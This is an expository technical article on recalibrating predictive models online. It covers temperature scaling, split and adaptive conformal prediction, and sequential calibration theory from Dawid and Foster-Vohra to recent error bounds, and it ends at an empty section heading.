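# Recalibrating a model's confidence online: adaptive conformal methods, feedback control and their failure modes

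## Confidence, calibration and why a single correction goes out of date

A predictive model usually attaches a measure of confidence to its prediction. A classifier that reads chest X-rays may assign a probability of 0.8 that a patient has pneumonia. A model that forecasts a town's electricity demand for tomorrow may give an interval of 40 to 58 megawatts, and such intervals are supposed to contain the actual demand nine times in ten. In both cases, the model computes a raw output, and a rule called the confidence mapping converts it into the probability or interval. Recalibration changes this rule, but not the model, so that confidence matches observed frequency. Online recalibration repeats this after every observed outcome for as long as the model is in use. It is needed because many models give the wrong confidence from the start, and because a correction that was right when engineers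 fitted it stops being right when conditions change.

A model's stated probability p is calibrated if the event happens on a fraction p of the occasions when the model states it. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 100 predictions at confidence 0.8, of which 80 should be correct. Calibration is a property of groups of predictions, so a single patient's outcome cannot confirm or refute a 0.8. For intervals, the corresponding property is coverage, the share of occasions on which the outcome falls inside the interval. The user chooses a target miss rate α, and α = 0.1 means a target of 90% coverage. An interval is one kind of prediction set, the set of outcomes a method lists as plausible. For the X-ray classifier, the set would be a short list of diagnoses.

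Neither calibration nor coverage makes a prediction informative. A classifier that gives every patient the hospital's overall pneumonia rate is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help the doctor distinguish one patient from another. Similarly, *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) points out that a method can achieve coverage by including every possible outcome in its prediction set on every round. Prediction sets therefore have to be small as well as reliable.

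### Correcting once

Guo and colleagues measured the calibration of the image and text classifiers of their day. They used expected calibration error, which sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins. For a 110-layer network classifying images into 100 classes, the error was 16.53%, mostly from overconfidence. The usual remedy is to fit a very small correction to labelled examples held out from training. Platt scaling, for a yes-or-no classifier, replaces the raw output z with az + b before the logistic function converts it to a probability, and picks the a and b that make the held-out labels most probable. Temperature scaling divides all the raw outputs by a single number T. If a two-class model's raw outputs differ by 2, its confidence is 0.88 at T = 1 and 0.73 at T = 2. The order of the classes does not change, so neither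 does the accuracy. Temperature scaling reduced the 110-layer network's error from 16.53% to 1.26%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) still describes it as the simplest and most effective correction of its kind. But Guo and colleagues state that these corrections require the held-out examples and the later cases to come from the same distribution.

Split conformal prediction does the corresponding job for prediction sets, and it comes with a proof. The version in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) starts with a score, which measures how badly an outcome disagrees with the model's prediction. For the demand forecast, the natural score is the absolute error in megawatts. The method computes the scores of n past cases that were not used to fit the model, sorts them from smallest to largest, and takes the one in position (1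 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, as the threshold. The prediction set for a new case contains every outcome whose score is at or below the threshold. With 99 past scores and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 90th smallest error, because 0.9 × 100 = 90. If that error is 9 megawatts and the model forecasts 49, the interval runs from 40 to 58.

The proof uses only the rank of the new day's score, still unknown, among 100 scores: the new one and the 99 old ones. If nothing distinguishes the new day from the others, its score is equally likely to hold any of the 100 ranks (ties aside). The interval contains the outcome exactly when the new score is among the 90 smallest, which has probability 90/100. The argument does not depend on the quality of the model or the shape of the error distribution, so a bad model gets wide intervals that still cover the outcome at the same rate.

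The exact form of "nothing distinguishes the new day" is exchangeability, which means that the joint distribution of the scores stays the same under every reordering. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a fixed pool. Outcomes can be exchangeable without being independent. For example, if two yes-or-no outcomes disagree three times in four, and yes-then-no is as likely as no-then-yes, they are exchangeable even though each carries information about the other.

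The score can also be the error divided by an estimate of the local noise, which makes the intervals wider on days that are hard to forecast. For a classifier, the score can be the negative of the estimated probability, and the set then contains every label whose probability meets a cutoff. The choice of score affects the size and shape of the sets but not the guarantee.

Even with exchangeable data, the 90% is an average over possible calibration sets. If the 99 days in a calibration set happen to be unusually easy, the threshold will be too low and will stay too low. For independent draws without ties, Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the coverage from a particular set of 99 scores follows a Beta(90, 10) distribution, with mean 0.9 and a standard deviation of about 0.03, so roughly two calibration sets in three give coverage between 87% and 93%. With 999 scores, the standard deviation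 falls to about 0.01. With eight scores or fewer, the formula gives a position beyond the end of the list, so the prediction set has to contain everything.

### When conditions change

Suppose the town's forecast errors are spread evenly between 0 and 10 megawatts. The 90th smallest of 99 such errors is 9 megawatts on average, and an interval of 9 megawatts either side of the forecast covers 90% of days. Then a large factory opens and every error doubles, so errors are now spread evenly between 0 and 20 megawatts. The same interval covers 9/20 of days, or 45%, while the stated confidence remains 90%. The rank argument fails because half of the new errors exceed 10 megawatts, which no old error did. A new error is therefore larger than all 99 old ones at least half the time, instead of one time in a hundred.

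How far coverage falls when errors double depends on the shape of their distribution. If the threshold was initially at the exact 90% point, coverage falls to 59% for forecast errors that follow a normal distribution centred on zero. It falls to 68% if their absolute size follows an exponential distribution, whose long tail puts the initial threshold far out. Smaller errors make the interval too wide instead: if the evenly spread errors halve, the old interval covers every day but is twice as wide as 90% coverage requires.

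Stated probabilities become outdated in the same way. Suppose that 80 out of 100 patients to whom the X-ray classifier assigned 0.8 used to have pneumonia. If a change of season or scanner doubles the mistakes from 20 to 40, the correct probability is 0.6, but the classifier still reports 0.8 because it uses the temperature parameter that engineers fitted last year.

Some remedies do not require continuous correction. If the mix of cases has changed but the relation between inputs and outcomes has not, as when a clinic starts to see older patients, one can restore the guarantee by weighting each old score by the ratio of the new frequency of that kind of case to its old frequency, provided these ratios are known. One can also test for when the old correction has gone out of date. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a running test that can detect a change, though it does not supply a new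 threshold. The test turns each new score's rank into a factor and multiplies the factors together. Under exchangeability, the chance that the product ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, so a product that large is evidence of a change.

Coverage can still drift far from its target when the threshold is regularly recomputed from recent data. In *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, Gibbs and Candès (2021) forecast the daily volatility of stocks with a standard financial model. Every day they refitted the model and recomputed the 90% threshold on the last 1,250 trading days, about five years. With the level held fixed at α = 0.1, coverage within two-year windows strayed far from 90%, and during the 2008 financial crisis the prediction sets failed to cover the volatility of Fannie Mae, the American mortgage company. Gibbs and Candès plotted four of twelve stocks, chosen because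 the failure was clear in them, so the experiment shows that such failures happen but gives little evidence of how often.

The demand example shows why a long window adapts slowly. Three months of trading after an abrupt change, only about 5% of the days in a 1,250-day window postdate it. If the errors are evenly spread and have doubled, the recomputed threshold has by then risen only from 9 to 9.2 megawatts, and coverage has recovered only from 45% to 46%. A 99-day window would catch up much sooner, but with only 99 scores, its coverage would have a three-point scatter even when nothing is changing.

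### Correction by feedback

A recomputed threshold still doesn't take into account whether recent intervals contained the true values. This makes the method open-loop, which a control textbook from Pearson defines as having a controller that does not use a measurement of the quantity it is meant to control. A closed-loop, or feedback, system does use one. For example, a thermostat measures the room's temperature and switches the heating accordingly, whatever the reason for the cold.

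The same loop can govern a prediction interval without any information about the factory. The target miss rate is α. The measured error is 1 − α after a miss and −α after a covered round, or +0.9 and −0.1 in the example. After each round, the loop multiplies this error by a step size, or gain, and adds the result to the threshold. With a step size of 1 megawatt, a miss raises the threshold by 0.9 megawatts and a covered day lowers it by 0.1. Nine covered days cancel one miss, so the threshold stays level on average only when one day in ten is a miss.

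These lopsided corrections have a second derivation, from a loss function. The pinball loss charges a threshold q for an observed score s as follows:

- (1 − α)(s − q) if s is above q, a miss;
- α(q − s) if s is at or below q, a covered round.

With α = 0.1, each megawatt by which the threshold falls short adds nine times as much loss as each megawatt of excess. As q rises, the expected loss changes at the rate α × P(covered) − (1 − α) × P(miss), which simplifies to P(covered) − (1 − α). This rate is negative when coverage is below 90% and positive when it is above, so the expected loss is smallest at the threshold that covers 90% of scores. For the 99 past scores, the slope of the total loss is k − 89.1, where k is the number of scores at or below q. The slope changes from negative to positive at the 90th smallest score, which is the same threshold as before.

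Split conformal prediction can thus be read as minimizing the pinball loss over a fixed batch. When data arrive one at a time, one can instead take a small downhill step on each round's loss. The slope is −(1 − α) after a miss and α after a covered round (*Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms*, 2026), so this step is the feedback correction already described, in which the interval's radius grows after a miss and shrinks otherwise (*Adaptive Conformal Inference by Betting*, 2024). *Gradient Equilibrium in Online Learning* (2025) describes adaptive conformal inference, the 2021 method of Gibbs and Candès, as an instance of this kind of descent.

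A method can correct either the threshold itself or the level, which is the miss rate it uses to calculate the quantile. If errors follow an exponential distribution and double in size, the right threshold is the old 99% point, so changing the level from 0.1 to 0.01 brings coverage back to 90%. If errors are evenly spread, no level restores exactly 90% coverage. The old scores stop at 10 megawatts and the new conditions require a threshold of 18, but a method that can only pick among old scores cannot set a threshold between 10 and infinity. Gibbs and Candès therefore require the calibration scores to span the bulk of the new ones.

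Gibbs and Candès describe the choice of step size as a trade-off between adaptability and stability, and no formula removes it. A large step follows changes quickly but also reacts to every chance miss, while a very small step has almost no effect. Delayed outcomes make the problem worse, because new predictions meanwhile use a threshold that reflects old conditions. Electricity demand is known within a day, but a lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays. Accumulated error can also keep driving a correction after its cause has gone (windup), or make the threshold depend on how current conditions came about (hysteresis).

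### What a method can guarantee on any sequence

*The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) distinguishes two guarantees that are both called coverage. Instantaneous coverage is the probability, given everything observed so far, that the next set contains the next outcome. Long-run coverage means that the share of misses approaches α over many rounds. Guaranteeing instantaneous coverage requires assumptions about how the data arise, but a method can achieve long-run coverage on any sequence, including one that an opponent chooses.

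Suppose outcomes lie between 0 and 1, and a method guarantees 90% coverage on the next round for every possible continuation of the data. The next outcome could then be drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, independently of the past. The probability that a set contains such an outcome equals the set's total length, so the method's sets must have an average length of at least 0.9. Srinivas (2025), in *Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees*, notes that a random subset of that size, chosen without using the data, does just as well. If the method does not randomize, even a length of 0.9 is too little, because the next outcome may be any point that the set leaves out. Past data can help only to the extent that they restrict what may come next, which they do not do for an arbitrary sequence.

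This argument does not apply to long-run coverage, because later rounds can compensate for a miss on an earlier one. For the same reason, long-run coverage alone is a weak requirement. Suppose a forecaster predicts a range containing every possible level of demand for nine days, predicts an empty set on the tenth, and then repeats the cycle. The miss rate is exactly 10% over every ten days, whatever the demand, even though the forecaster never looks at any outcomes.

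## Probability forecasts that stay calibrated on any sequence, from 1982

Long-run guarantees on arbitrary sequences are older for probability forecasts than for prediction sets. The guarantees for probability forecasts grew out of the question of whether a weather forecaster who announces a probability of rain every day, and sees each day's weather before making the next forecast, can be sure of being calibrated in the long run.

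In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), Dawid proved that a coherent forecaster must expect to be well calibrated. Coherent means that the forecaster's probabilities obey the laws of probability, so that no combination of bets at those odds is certain to lose. Suppose each forecast is the forecaster's probability of rain given everything seen so far. A test set can be any selection of days, such as all days with a forecast near 30% or all days that follow a dry day, as long as the decision to include each day is made before seeing its weather. If the test set grows without limit, the forecaster must assign probability one to the gap between its average forecast and its frequency of rain shrinking to zero. This is because, under the forecaster's own probabilities, each forecast error has mean zero given the past, so the errors average out.

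But this "probability one" is also the forecaster's own. Suppose a forecaster names the median of tomorrow's maximum temperature every day, and 80% of the temperatures turn out higher. Under the forecaster's own distribution, whether each temperature exceeded its median was an independent fair coin flip, so even a very long record of this kind has no bearing on tomorrow and cannot justify the obvious response of naming higher values. Dawid accepted the consequence: "If you wish to recalibrate sequential forecasts, you are being incoherent." He counted this against the theory of coherence, not against recalibration. He argued that forecasters should treat their own distribution as tentatively as users treat a diagnostic program, which they modify once its predictions conflict with the facts. Joseph Kadane objected in a published comment that no finite record can contradict a statement about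 a limit, and that a complete distribution already specifies how to respond to every possible record.

A distribution that was both coherent and calibrated for every possible sequence of outcomes would have resolved the conflict. Dawid doubted that one exists but did not rule it out.

### Why every deterministic rule fails somewhere

*Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (Oakes, 1985) gives a one-page proof that no forecasting rule can guarantee calibration if the chance of rain may depend on its forecast. When the forecast x is at most ½, the proof sets the probability of rain to x + ½, and otherwise to 1 − x. It then rains on 80% of the days with a 30% forecast and 30% of the days with a 70% forecast, and no forecast matches the frequency of rain on the days it is issued.

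An even simpler argument uses no randomness. Suppose it rains whenever the forecast is below one half and stays dry otherwise. Each stated probability is then wrong by at least 0.5. Anyone who knows a deterministic rule can compute its forecasts in advance and write down a fixed sequence of zeros and ones on which it fails. The argument covers every rule that turns past data into a single number, including a neural network whose engineers refit its temperature after every outcome.

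### Randomizing the last digit

*Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) showed that a forecaster who randomizes can be calibrated on every sequence. The opponent who chooses the outcomes may know the forecaster's method and all past forecasts and outcomes, but must fix each day's outcome before seeing that day's random draw. Hart (2022) reports in *Calibrated Forecasts* that several journals rejected the paper without review because the result "cannot be true", and that it was published seven years after the technical report.

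Let n(p) be the number of rounds with forecast p, and m(p) the number of those rounds in which the event happened. The calibration error over T rounds is the sum of |m(p) − p × n(p)| over all values p the forecaster used. For example, 20 forecasts of 35% should come with 7 rainy days, so if 11 are rainy, this adds 4 to the error. Dividing the error by T gives the average gap between forecast and frequency. The forecaster succeeds if the error grows more slowly than T, because the average gap then goes to zero.

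Foster (1999), in *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem*, gives an algorithm that is almost identical to the first one Foster and Vohra found in 1991. It divides the range from 0 to 1 into m cells of equal width and uses only their midpoints as forecasts. With ten cells, the possible forecasts are 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%. Each round then goes as follows:

1. If the frequency of rain after some cell's forecast lies inside that cell, state that cell's midpoint. A cell without any forecasts yet also qualifies.
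2. Otherwise, find two neighbouring cells such that it has rained too often after the lower forecast and too rarely after the upper one, and pick one of the two at random.

Such a pair always exists when no cell qualifies under step 1. A frequency cannot lie below the lowest cell or above the highest, so the lowest cell must have had too much rain and the highest too little. Somewhere between them, a cell with too much rain must therefore be followed by one with too little.

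Suppose it rained on 11 of the 20 days with a forecast of 35%, and on 7 of the 20 days with a forecast of 45%. The boundary between these two cells is 40%, which corresponds to 8 rainy days in 20. The lower cell therefore has a surplus of 3 rainy days and the upper cell a shortage of 1. The algorithm chooses 35% with probability 1/4 and 45% with probability 3/4, so that the probability times the surplus or shortage is the same for both cells.

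With these odds, the expected sum of squared discrepancies grows only slightly whether it rains or stays dry. The sum is now 9 + 1 = 10. If it rains, the surplus grows to 3.6 after a forecast of 35%, or the shortage shrinks to 0.4 after a forecast of 45%, and the expected sum is 10.36. If it stays dry, the surplus shrinks to 2.6 or the shortage grows to 1.4, and the expected sum is 10.16. In general, the expected sum rises by at most 1 per round, so it is at most T after T rounds. If the squared discrepancies in m cells add up to T, the discrepancies themselves add up to at most √(mT). The distance from a cell's midpoint to its edge contributes up to T/(2m) more. Using more cells reduces the T/(2m) term but increases the √(mT) term, and both are of order T^(2/3) when m is near T^(1/3).

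The forecaster loses very little precision because, as Foster notes, the randomization hides only the last digit of the forecast. Randomizing still defeats an opponent who makes it rain whenever the forecast is below one half, because near one half the forecaster picks randomly between 45% and 55%, and the opponent cannot know which it will be. The guarantee fails if the opponent learns the pick before the outcome is fixed. Foster and Hart, in *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics*, show that a deterministic procedure can guarantee a milder form of calibration, which pools nearby forecasts when computing the error. This guarantee holds even if the opponent sees the forecast in advance.

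Sergiu Hart found a different proof in 1995, which does not produce an algorithm but underlies most of the later improvements. The proof restricts the forecaster to N equally spaced probabilities and fixes T in advance, so that both players have finitely many strategies. If the opponent's strategy is known, including the odds of any coin flips in it, the forecaster can easily stay calibrated by working out the current chance of rain and rounding it to the nearest allowed value. Rounding adds at most T/(2N) to the error, and luck adds at most ½√(NT) on average. When T = N³, the two add up to T/N, which equals T^(2/3). Von Neumann's minimax theorem removes the assumption that the forecaster knows the strategy. In a finite game with randomized strategies, if every strategy of the opponent has a good enough reply, then one strategy is good enough against all of them.

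Under this bound, the expected average gap is at most 0.1 after 1,000 rounds and at most 0.01 after a million. The expectation is over the forecaster's random draws, and over the opponent's too if the opponent randomizes. A single run can do worse, because an expected gap of 0.01 is compatible with a 10% chance of a gap of 0.1. Foster and Vohra (2011) explain in *Calibration* that their original theorem also gives calibration with probability one on every sequence. That probability is again over the algorithm's own randomization, so the theorem requires no belief about the weather, whereas Dawid's theorem holds only if the forecaster's beliefs about the weather are right.

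### How fast the error can fall

Fair coin flips show that the error cannot always be small. The best forecast is 50% every time, but the number of heads in a million flips differs from 500,000 by about 400 on average, and this difference grows like √T. The true rate could lie anywhere between √T and T^(2/3), which is 10,000 for a million rounds, and nobody narrowed this range for two decades.

Qiao and Valiant (2020), in *Stronger Calibration Lower Bounds via Sidestepping*, were the first to raise the lower bound, to T^0.528. Proving such a bound is difficult because a forecaster can repair past errors with dishonest forecasts. Suppose the outcomes are random for the first third of the rounds, then all ones, then all zeros. If too few ones came up in the first third, a forecaster who said 50% can keep saying 50% during the ones, although they are certain, until the record balances. Qiao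 and Valiant's opponent tries to prevent this by moving away from the accumulated error. When ones have been too frequent after forecasts of 50%, the opponent raises the chance of a one to 75%, so that more forecasts of 50% would increase the surplus. Each such move halves the range of usable probabilities, so the opponent can't keep making it at every stage. The construction therefore protects only a substantial fraction of the errors from repair.

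Their proof replaces forecasting with a game on a row of cells, one for each forecast value. A plus or minus sign in a cell marks the direction of the error there. One player points to an empty cell, and the other puts a sign in it and may erase minus signs to its left and plus signs to its right. The erased signs represent errors that the forecaster can now repair. In *Breaking the $T^{2/3}$ Barrier for Sequential Calibration*, Dagan, Golowich and colleagues (2024) let the first player reuse emptied cells. They showed that if the second player can always keep the number of surviving signs to order n^(1−ε) after n rounds on n cells, some forecaster has an error of order T^(2/3 − ε/18). They proved that the second player can do this for some positive ε, but did not give its value. They also raised the lower bound to T^0.54389, using an opponent who cannot react to the forecasts.

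The proof uses the minimax theorem to show that their forecaster exists, but it gives no practical way to compute the forecasts. *Efficient Sequential Calibration with $O(T^{2/3-\epsilon})$ Error Bound* (Zhang, July 2026) supplies an algorithm. It feeds an estimate of the chance of rain into the procedure of Dagan and colleagues, and a second layer, similar in spirit to Foster's algorithm, controls the error from using an estimate. The algorithm's calibration error is of order log T × T^(2/3 − ε/18), with the same unspecified ε. It is efficient only in the theoretical sense that its running time is polynomial. The running time is of order T^(7/2) log T, and T^(7/2) alone is 10^21 for a million rounds.

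In October 2026, Dai and Fishelson's *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$* gave the first explicit exponent below 2/3, which is 0.662942288. The best possible exponent therefore lies between 0.54389 and 0.662942288. Ignoring constants, the new exponent reduces the error over a million rounds from 10,000 to about 9,500. The proof again relies on the minimax theorem. For smooth calibration, which pools nearby forecasts, *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (2026) settled the rate at √T in November.

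### Calibrated forecasts that say nothing

Suppose rainy and dry days alternate forever. Foster and Hart (2023) compare a forecaster who says 100% before every rainy day and 0% before every dry day with one who always says 50%. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the constant forecast is uninformative because it doesn't distinguish rainy days from dry ones. The Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, is 0 for the informative forecaster and 0.25 for the constant one. Foster and Vohra add a forecaster who says 90% before rainy days and 10% before dry ones. This forecaster is not calibrated, but has a Brier score of only 0.01 and is far more useful than the one who always says 50%.

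Checking calibration separately on odd and even days would expose the constant 50% forecast here. But if two dry days alternate with two rainy ones, half of the odd days and half of the even days are rainy, and the constant forecast passes again. Adding more tests does not solve the problem. Foster and Vohra describe a theorem of Alvaro Sandroni about tests that give a result after finitely many rounds. If a forecaster who knows the true probabilities nearly always passes such a test, someone who knows nothing about the weather can also pass it with high probability on every sequence. Good calibration is therefore no evidence of expertise, and useful forecasts need information from another source.

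### Recalibrating a given model

Kuleshov and Ermon (2016), in *Estimating Uncertainty Online Against an Adversary*, take that information from an existing model. Their method divides the model's raw probabilities into intervals and runs a separate calibrated forecaster for each one. When the X-ray classifier outputs 0.83, for example, the forecaster for outputs between 0.8 and 0.9 determines the reported probability. The method then uses the patient's outcome to update only that forecaster.

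The combined forecasts are calibrated because each forecaster's are. They are also nearly as accurate as the model's, because a calibrated forecaster does at least as well in the long run as any constant forecast, and the model's output is almost constant within a narrow interval. This reasoning requires a proper loss, such as squared error, whose expected value is smallest when the forecaster states the true probability. Absolute error is not proper. On the repeating sequence 0, 0, 1, a calibrated constant forecast of 1/3 has an average absolute error of 4/9, while always forecasting 0 has an average error of 1/3. Kuleshov and Ermon prove that under an improper loss, no method can guarantee recalibration without loss of accuracy, including one-off corrections such as Platt scaling.

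Dividing the data into intervals of width ε slows convergence by a factor of about 1/√ε, because each forecaster receives only a fraction of the outcomes. Online Platt scaling avoids the division by updating two numbers that all cases share.

In Kuleshov and Ermon's first experiment, the outcomes were fair coin flips, and the model gave a probability of 0.7 before every 1 and 0.3 before every 0. It distinguished the outcomes perfectly but with the wrong confidence. A calibrated forecaster that ignored the model reached a low calibration error after about 300 observations by always predicting 0.5. The recalibrated model was equally well calibrated and predicted the outcomes perfectly. Kuleshov and Ermon also predicted type 1 diabetes from the genetic data of 3,443 people, one person at a time. The raw scores were well calibrated only between 0.4 and 0.6. Recalibration made them almost perfectly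 calibrated, with a squared error within 0.01 of the original model's. Recalibration also helped a question-answering system whose raw probabilities were poor below 0.9.

None of these three experiments included a deliberate change of conditions. Another experiment tested the method against an adversary that chose 0 when the forecast was above one half and 1 otherwise, and Kuleshov and Ermon report that the method became calibrated. By the argument against deterministic rules, that is impossible if the adversary sees the forecast actually drawn, so the result can hold only if the adversary responded to less information, such as the average of the possible forecasts.

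*Optimal Recalibration of an Online Predictor* (Hu, Tian and Yang, 2026) determines how many rounds recalibration needs to reach an average calibration gap of at most ε, with a squared error at most ε² above the model's. Kuleshov and Ermon's method needs on the order of 1/ε⁸ rounds, a method from 2024 needs 1/ε⁴, and the new one needs 1/ε³. For ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, these are 100 million, 10,000 and 1,000 rounds. Hu and colleagues also prove that no recalibration method can improve on the 1/ε³ rate. Dagan and colleagues showed that a forecaster who only has to be calibrated can do so in fewer rounds, so keeping the model's accuracy provably takes more data. The new algorithm also extends to calibeating, which requires the new forecasts to improve on the model's squared error by the part due to miscalibration.

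## Adaptive conformal inference, 2021

A probability forecaster has to randomize to be calibrated on every sequence, and its calibration error then shrinks slowly. Coverage is much easier to guarantee. Adaptive conformal inference (ACI), introduced by Gibbs and Candès in 2021, reaches its target miss rate on every sequence without randomizing, and the algorithm and proof each take only a few lines. It works like split conformal prediction, except that it computes the threshold from an adjustable level α_t instead of the fixed target α.

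### The rule

In round t, ACI takes the scores of past cases and uses their (1 − α_t) quantile as the threshold. When the true outcome arrives, err_t is 1 if the set missed it and 0 otherwise, and the next level is

α_(t+1) = α_t + γ(α − err_t).

Gibbs and Candès start at α_1 = α = 0.1 and use the step size γ = 0.005. A miss then lowers the level by 0.005 × 0.9 = 0.0045, and a covered round raises it by 0.005 × 0.1 = 0.0005. A lower level gives a higher threshold and therefore a larger set. With 1,250 past scores sorted from smallest to largest, the threshold is the score in position (1 − α_t) × 1,250, rounded up. Five rounds might go as follows:

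| Round | Level | Position of the threshold | Result | Next level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1000 | 1,125 | covered | 0.1005 |
| 2 | 0.1005 | 1,125 | covered | 0.1010 |
| 3 | 0.1010 | 1,124 | miss | 0.0965 |
| 4 | 0.0965 | 1,130 | miss | 0.0920 |
| 5 | 0.0920 | 1,135 | covered | 0.0925 |

Each miss moves the threshold up five or six places among the 1,250 past scores, which barely changes the interval. Engineers can refit the model and refresh the past scores between rounds, because the update depends only on whether the last set contained the outcome. Gibbs and Candès also tried replacing err_t with an average of all past errors, weighted towards recent ones. The level then moved more smoothly, but the results were almost the same.

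### The proof

The proof first shows that the level stays between −γ and 1 + γ. When the level is below 0, the method calls for a quantile above 100%, which Gibbs and Candès define as infinite. The set then contains every possible outcome, so a miss is impossible and the level must rise. Only a miss lowers the level, so it can fall only from 0 or higher. Each miss lowers it by γ(1 − α), which is less than γ, so it never drops below −γ. When the level is above 1, the threshold is minus infinity and the set is empty, so a miss is certain and the level must fall. By the same reasoning, it never exceeds 1 + γ.

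The second step adds up the updates for rounds 1 to T. All the intermediate levels cancel (the sum "telescopes"), which leaves

number of misses − αT = (α_1 − α_(T+1)) / γ.

The number of misses beyond the allowed αT therefore equals the drop in the level divided by the step size γ. For example, if exponentially distributed errors double in size, the level must fall from 0.1 to 0.01 to restore coverage. At γ = 0.005, that drop requires 0.09/0.005 = 18 excess misses, regardless of how many steps it takes.

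Because the level always stays between −γ and 1 + γ, the surplus is bounded. Dividing by T gives the guarantee: the share of misses differs from α by at most

(max(α_1, 1 − α_1) + γ) / (γT).

For α_1 = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, this bound is 0.905/(0.005T) = 181/T, which is 0.181 after 1,000 rounds and 0.018 after 10,000. Misses can fall short of the allowance by up to 181, which means the sets are too large, but they can exceed it by at most 0.105/0.005 = 21 because the level starts only 0.1 above zero. Over 10,000 rounds, there are therefore between 819 and 1,021 misses, whatever the data. Over 1,000 rounds, there are at most 121, and the guarantee does not rule out zero.

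The argument doesn't depend on the quality of the model or the origin of the data. It holds even if an opponent sees each prediction set before choosing the outcome. It also works for several loops at once. *Conformal Prediction Intervals with Tail-Specific Guarantees* (2026) runs one ACI loop for each end of an interval, which is useful when an unexpectedly high outcome is worse than an unexpectedly low one. With a target miss rate of 5% for each end and γ = 0.005, the total miss rate over T steps exceeds 10% by at most 382/T.

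A larger step size tightens the coverage bound, from 19/T at γ = 0.05 to 1.9/T at γ = 1. But large steps also make the sets oscillate, which the bound does not measure. With γ = 1, a single miss takes the level from 0.1 to −0.8, and the next eight sets contain every possible value.

### Infinite sets and clipping

The example of the town's electricity demand shows why the proof needs infinite sets. If the calibration scores stay fixed after the factory opens, the largest finite threshold is 10 megawatts, and intervals with that threshold cover demand on only half of the days. ACI lowers the level until it falls below zero, issues infinite intervals until the level is back above zero, and repeats the cycle. Since the finite intervals miss about half the time and the long-run miss rate must be the promised 10%, about four intervals in five are infinite and therefore worthless as forecasts.

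Clipping the level, for instance to the range from 0.001 to 0.999, keeps every set finite and nonempty but removes the coverage guarantee. The sum no longer telescopes, because a miss at the lower limit leaves the level unchanged. In the example, the level falls to 0.001 and stays there, the threshold remains near 10 megawatts, and coverage stays near 50% indefinitely. The guarantee also fails if the stored level moves freely and only the set shown to users is clipped, because misses can then continue after the level drops below zero, and the level can fall without limit.

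Zinflou (2026), in *SPLICE*, uses ACI in a system that fills 91-day gaps in electricity records. The system clips the level to a fixed range with γ = 0.01, and Zinflou states a bound of 99.8/T for any data-generating process. The proof sums the updates as if the clipping never took effect, so the bound fails whenever outcomes keep falling outside the widest set that the clipped level permits. The measured coverage of 93% to 95%, against a target of 95%, is unaffected, but it is an experimental result without a guarantee. Maor Lotan, Feldman and Romano (2026), in *How Efficient Is Your Agent?*, avoid this mistake. They adapt ACI to predict how many interactions an AI agent will need to complete a task, and they state the telescoping identity only for an "unprojected" update, one that never moves the level back into a permitted range. For long-run coverage they add a condition on the level,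 which holds if the level never drifts towards minus infinity.

While ACI's level is between 0 and 1, the proof requires nothing of the prediction sets. *Optimization-based Online Conformal Prediction for Multi-step Forecasting* (2025) uses this freedom to choose its own level for each set, and has to use ACI's level only when ACI's level leaves that range. The coverage guarantee still holds because the full and empty sets alone keep ACI's level bounded. The guarantee is therefore no evidence that the ordinary, finite sets are any good.

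If outcomes have known limits, an interval covering every possible outcome has finite width. Market rules cap French electricity prices, for example, so an interval spanning the permitted prices can replace an infinite one. Without such limits, infinite intervals leave the average width undefined. *Adaptive Conformal Predictions for Time Series* (Zaffran, Dieuleveut and colleagues, 2022) therefore reports either the median width or an average that uses the largest error in the test data to bound each infinite interval. In its simulations with α = 0.1, at most 0.06% of intervals were infinite at γ = 0.01, compared with 1% to 6% at γ = 0.05. Most of the infinite intervals at γ = 0.05 were unnecessary, since only 6% to 23% of them fell on rounds that the method with γ = 0.01 missed.

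One can also apply the feedback to the threshold instead of the level. *AdaptiveConformal* (Susmann, Chambaz and Josse, 2023) gives the corresponding bound as (D + γ)/(γT), where D is an upper limit on the scores and γ is now a step in the units of the score. This version doesn't need infinite sets, because no score can exceed a threshold above D. Without such a limit, the guarantee fails. For example, if a miss raises the threshold by 0.9 megawatts and the forecast error grows by 1 megawatt a day, the threshold never catches up.

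### Why coverage is easier than calibration

After a million rounds, ACI's miss rate is within 0.00018 of its target even in the worst case. Hart's bound for calibrated probabilities allows an expected gap of 0.01 after the same number of rounds, and it requires the forecaster to randomize. ACI's worst-case gap is also smaller than the standard deviation of the miss rate, 0.0003, for a forecaster who knows the exact 90% threshold for independent data. That forecaster does nothing to correct a chance surplus of misses, whereas ACI corrects it by making later sets larger.

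The two problems differ in how many averages must be kept on target. ACI has to control only one running total, the surplus of misses, and it can always force the next change in that total by predicting the full set or the empty set. A calibrated forecaster has to control a separate total for each probability it states. Forecasting 30% changes only the total for 30%, and an opponent who knows the forecast in advance can choose the weather that makes that total worse.

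Probability forecasting becomes just as easy if the forecaster only has to match the average forecast to the overall frequency of rain. Useless forecasts can meet this target. The forecaster can say 100% whenever there have been more rainy days than the sum of the forecasts so far, and 0% otherwise. A 100% forecast never increases the surplus of rainy days over that sum, and a 0% forecast never decreases it, so the two totals never differ by more than 1. After T days, the average forecast is therefore within 1/T of the frequency of rain on every sequence, without randomization.

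A method can achieve the right long-run coverage with useless sets, for example by alternating in a fixed cycle between sets that contain every outcome and sets that contain none. Susmann and colleagues point out that such a method has infinite regret (loss in excess of the best fixed setting). The guarantee also allows less extreme failures. If one day in five is turbulent, ACI could miss 5% of outcomes on calm days and 30% on turbulent ones, and still miss 10% overall. Showing that it behaves well over shorter periods requires experiments or further assumptions.

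### Stock volatility and election night

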